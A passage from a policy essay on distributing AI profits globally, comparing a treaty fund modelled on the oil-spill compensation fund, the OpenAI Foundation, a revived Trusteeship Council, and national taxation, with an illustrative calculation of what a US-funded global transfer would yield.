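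Treaty funds can do better. Under a 1992 treaty, companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year pay into a fund for the victims of tanker spills. Member governments report which companies owe money and must make sure they pay. A fisherman whose catch is ruined can sue the fund in his own country's courts. An AI fund could use nearly all of this design, with contributions based on computing power or revenue instead of tonnes of oil. But the United States never joined the oil fund and runs its own, and an AI fund without American companies would collect little.

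*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses benefit-sharing as a way to attract countries that are behind in AI to a safety treaty. This could work well as diplomacy, but people whose governments refused to sign would get nothing, even though they would have the same moral claim as everyone else. A trustee owes its duty to the beneficiaries whatever their governments do. A treaty fund could both attract countries and help people outside the treaty by reserving computing power for members and paying the poorest people wherever they live.

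The foundation has a great advantage over the other two because it already exists. It also has more money than they are likely to have for years, and two officials can take it to court. It is the weakest of the three on who decides how the benefits are divided, because a small board in San Francisco chooses how to benefit humanity and can reasonably fund research that most people never requested.

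Reviving the Trusteeship Council would not solve any of these problems. It never held money for the trust territories, and even under Damodaran's plan it would not hold any for AI. But its old procedures would suit a fund fairly well. A fund can produce an annual report with actual figures, and representatives of poor countries could question its directors about them in public. The OpenAI Foundation could agree now to such a hearing in front of any body willing to hold one, without a treaty or a Charter amendment.

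### Whether national taxes would do better

One objection is that governments can already tax large profits. Tax offices can demand records and seize assets, and voters can remove a government that wastes the money. O'Keefe and colleagues conceded that taxation might be better overall than their clause, and suggested releasing companies from the clause if the combined burden of the clause and taxes became too heavy.

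They replied that a tax collected in one country is mostly spent there. AI profits arise in a few countries, above all the United States, while the losses could fall anywhere people now work in call centres or clothing factories. A clause could send money across borders. Foreign aid could too, but Dennis and colleagues note that in 2023 only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7 per cent of national income.

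Countries without AI companies can still tax what those companies sell to their citizens. In 2021 more than 130 governments agreed to shift the right to tax some of the profits of the largest multinationals toward the countries where their customers live. The plan needed a treaty, which has never come into force, and in January 2025 President Trump declared that the deal had no effect in the United States. Even if the plan had worked, the poorest countries would have gained little, because their people buy the least.

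The reply therefore rebuts the claim that national taxes are enough, but it doesn't show that a global fund would raise more. Apart from gifts and shares that a foundation already holds, the money for such a fund has to come through the same few governments. If AI companies earned $1 trillion a year in the United States and paid the full federal rate of 21 per cent, Washington would collect $210 billion. If it gave a tenth of that to a global fund, the poorest billion people would each receive $21 a year. The United States already has a tax office that could collect the money, but it doesn't have a government that wants to share it.
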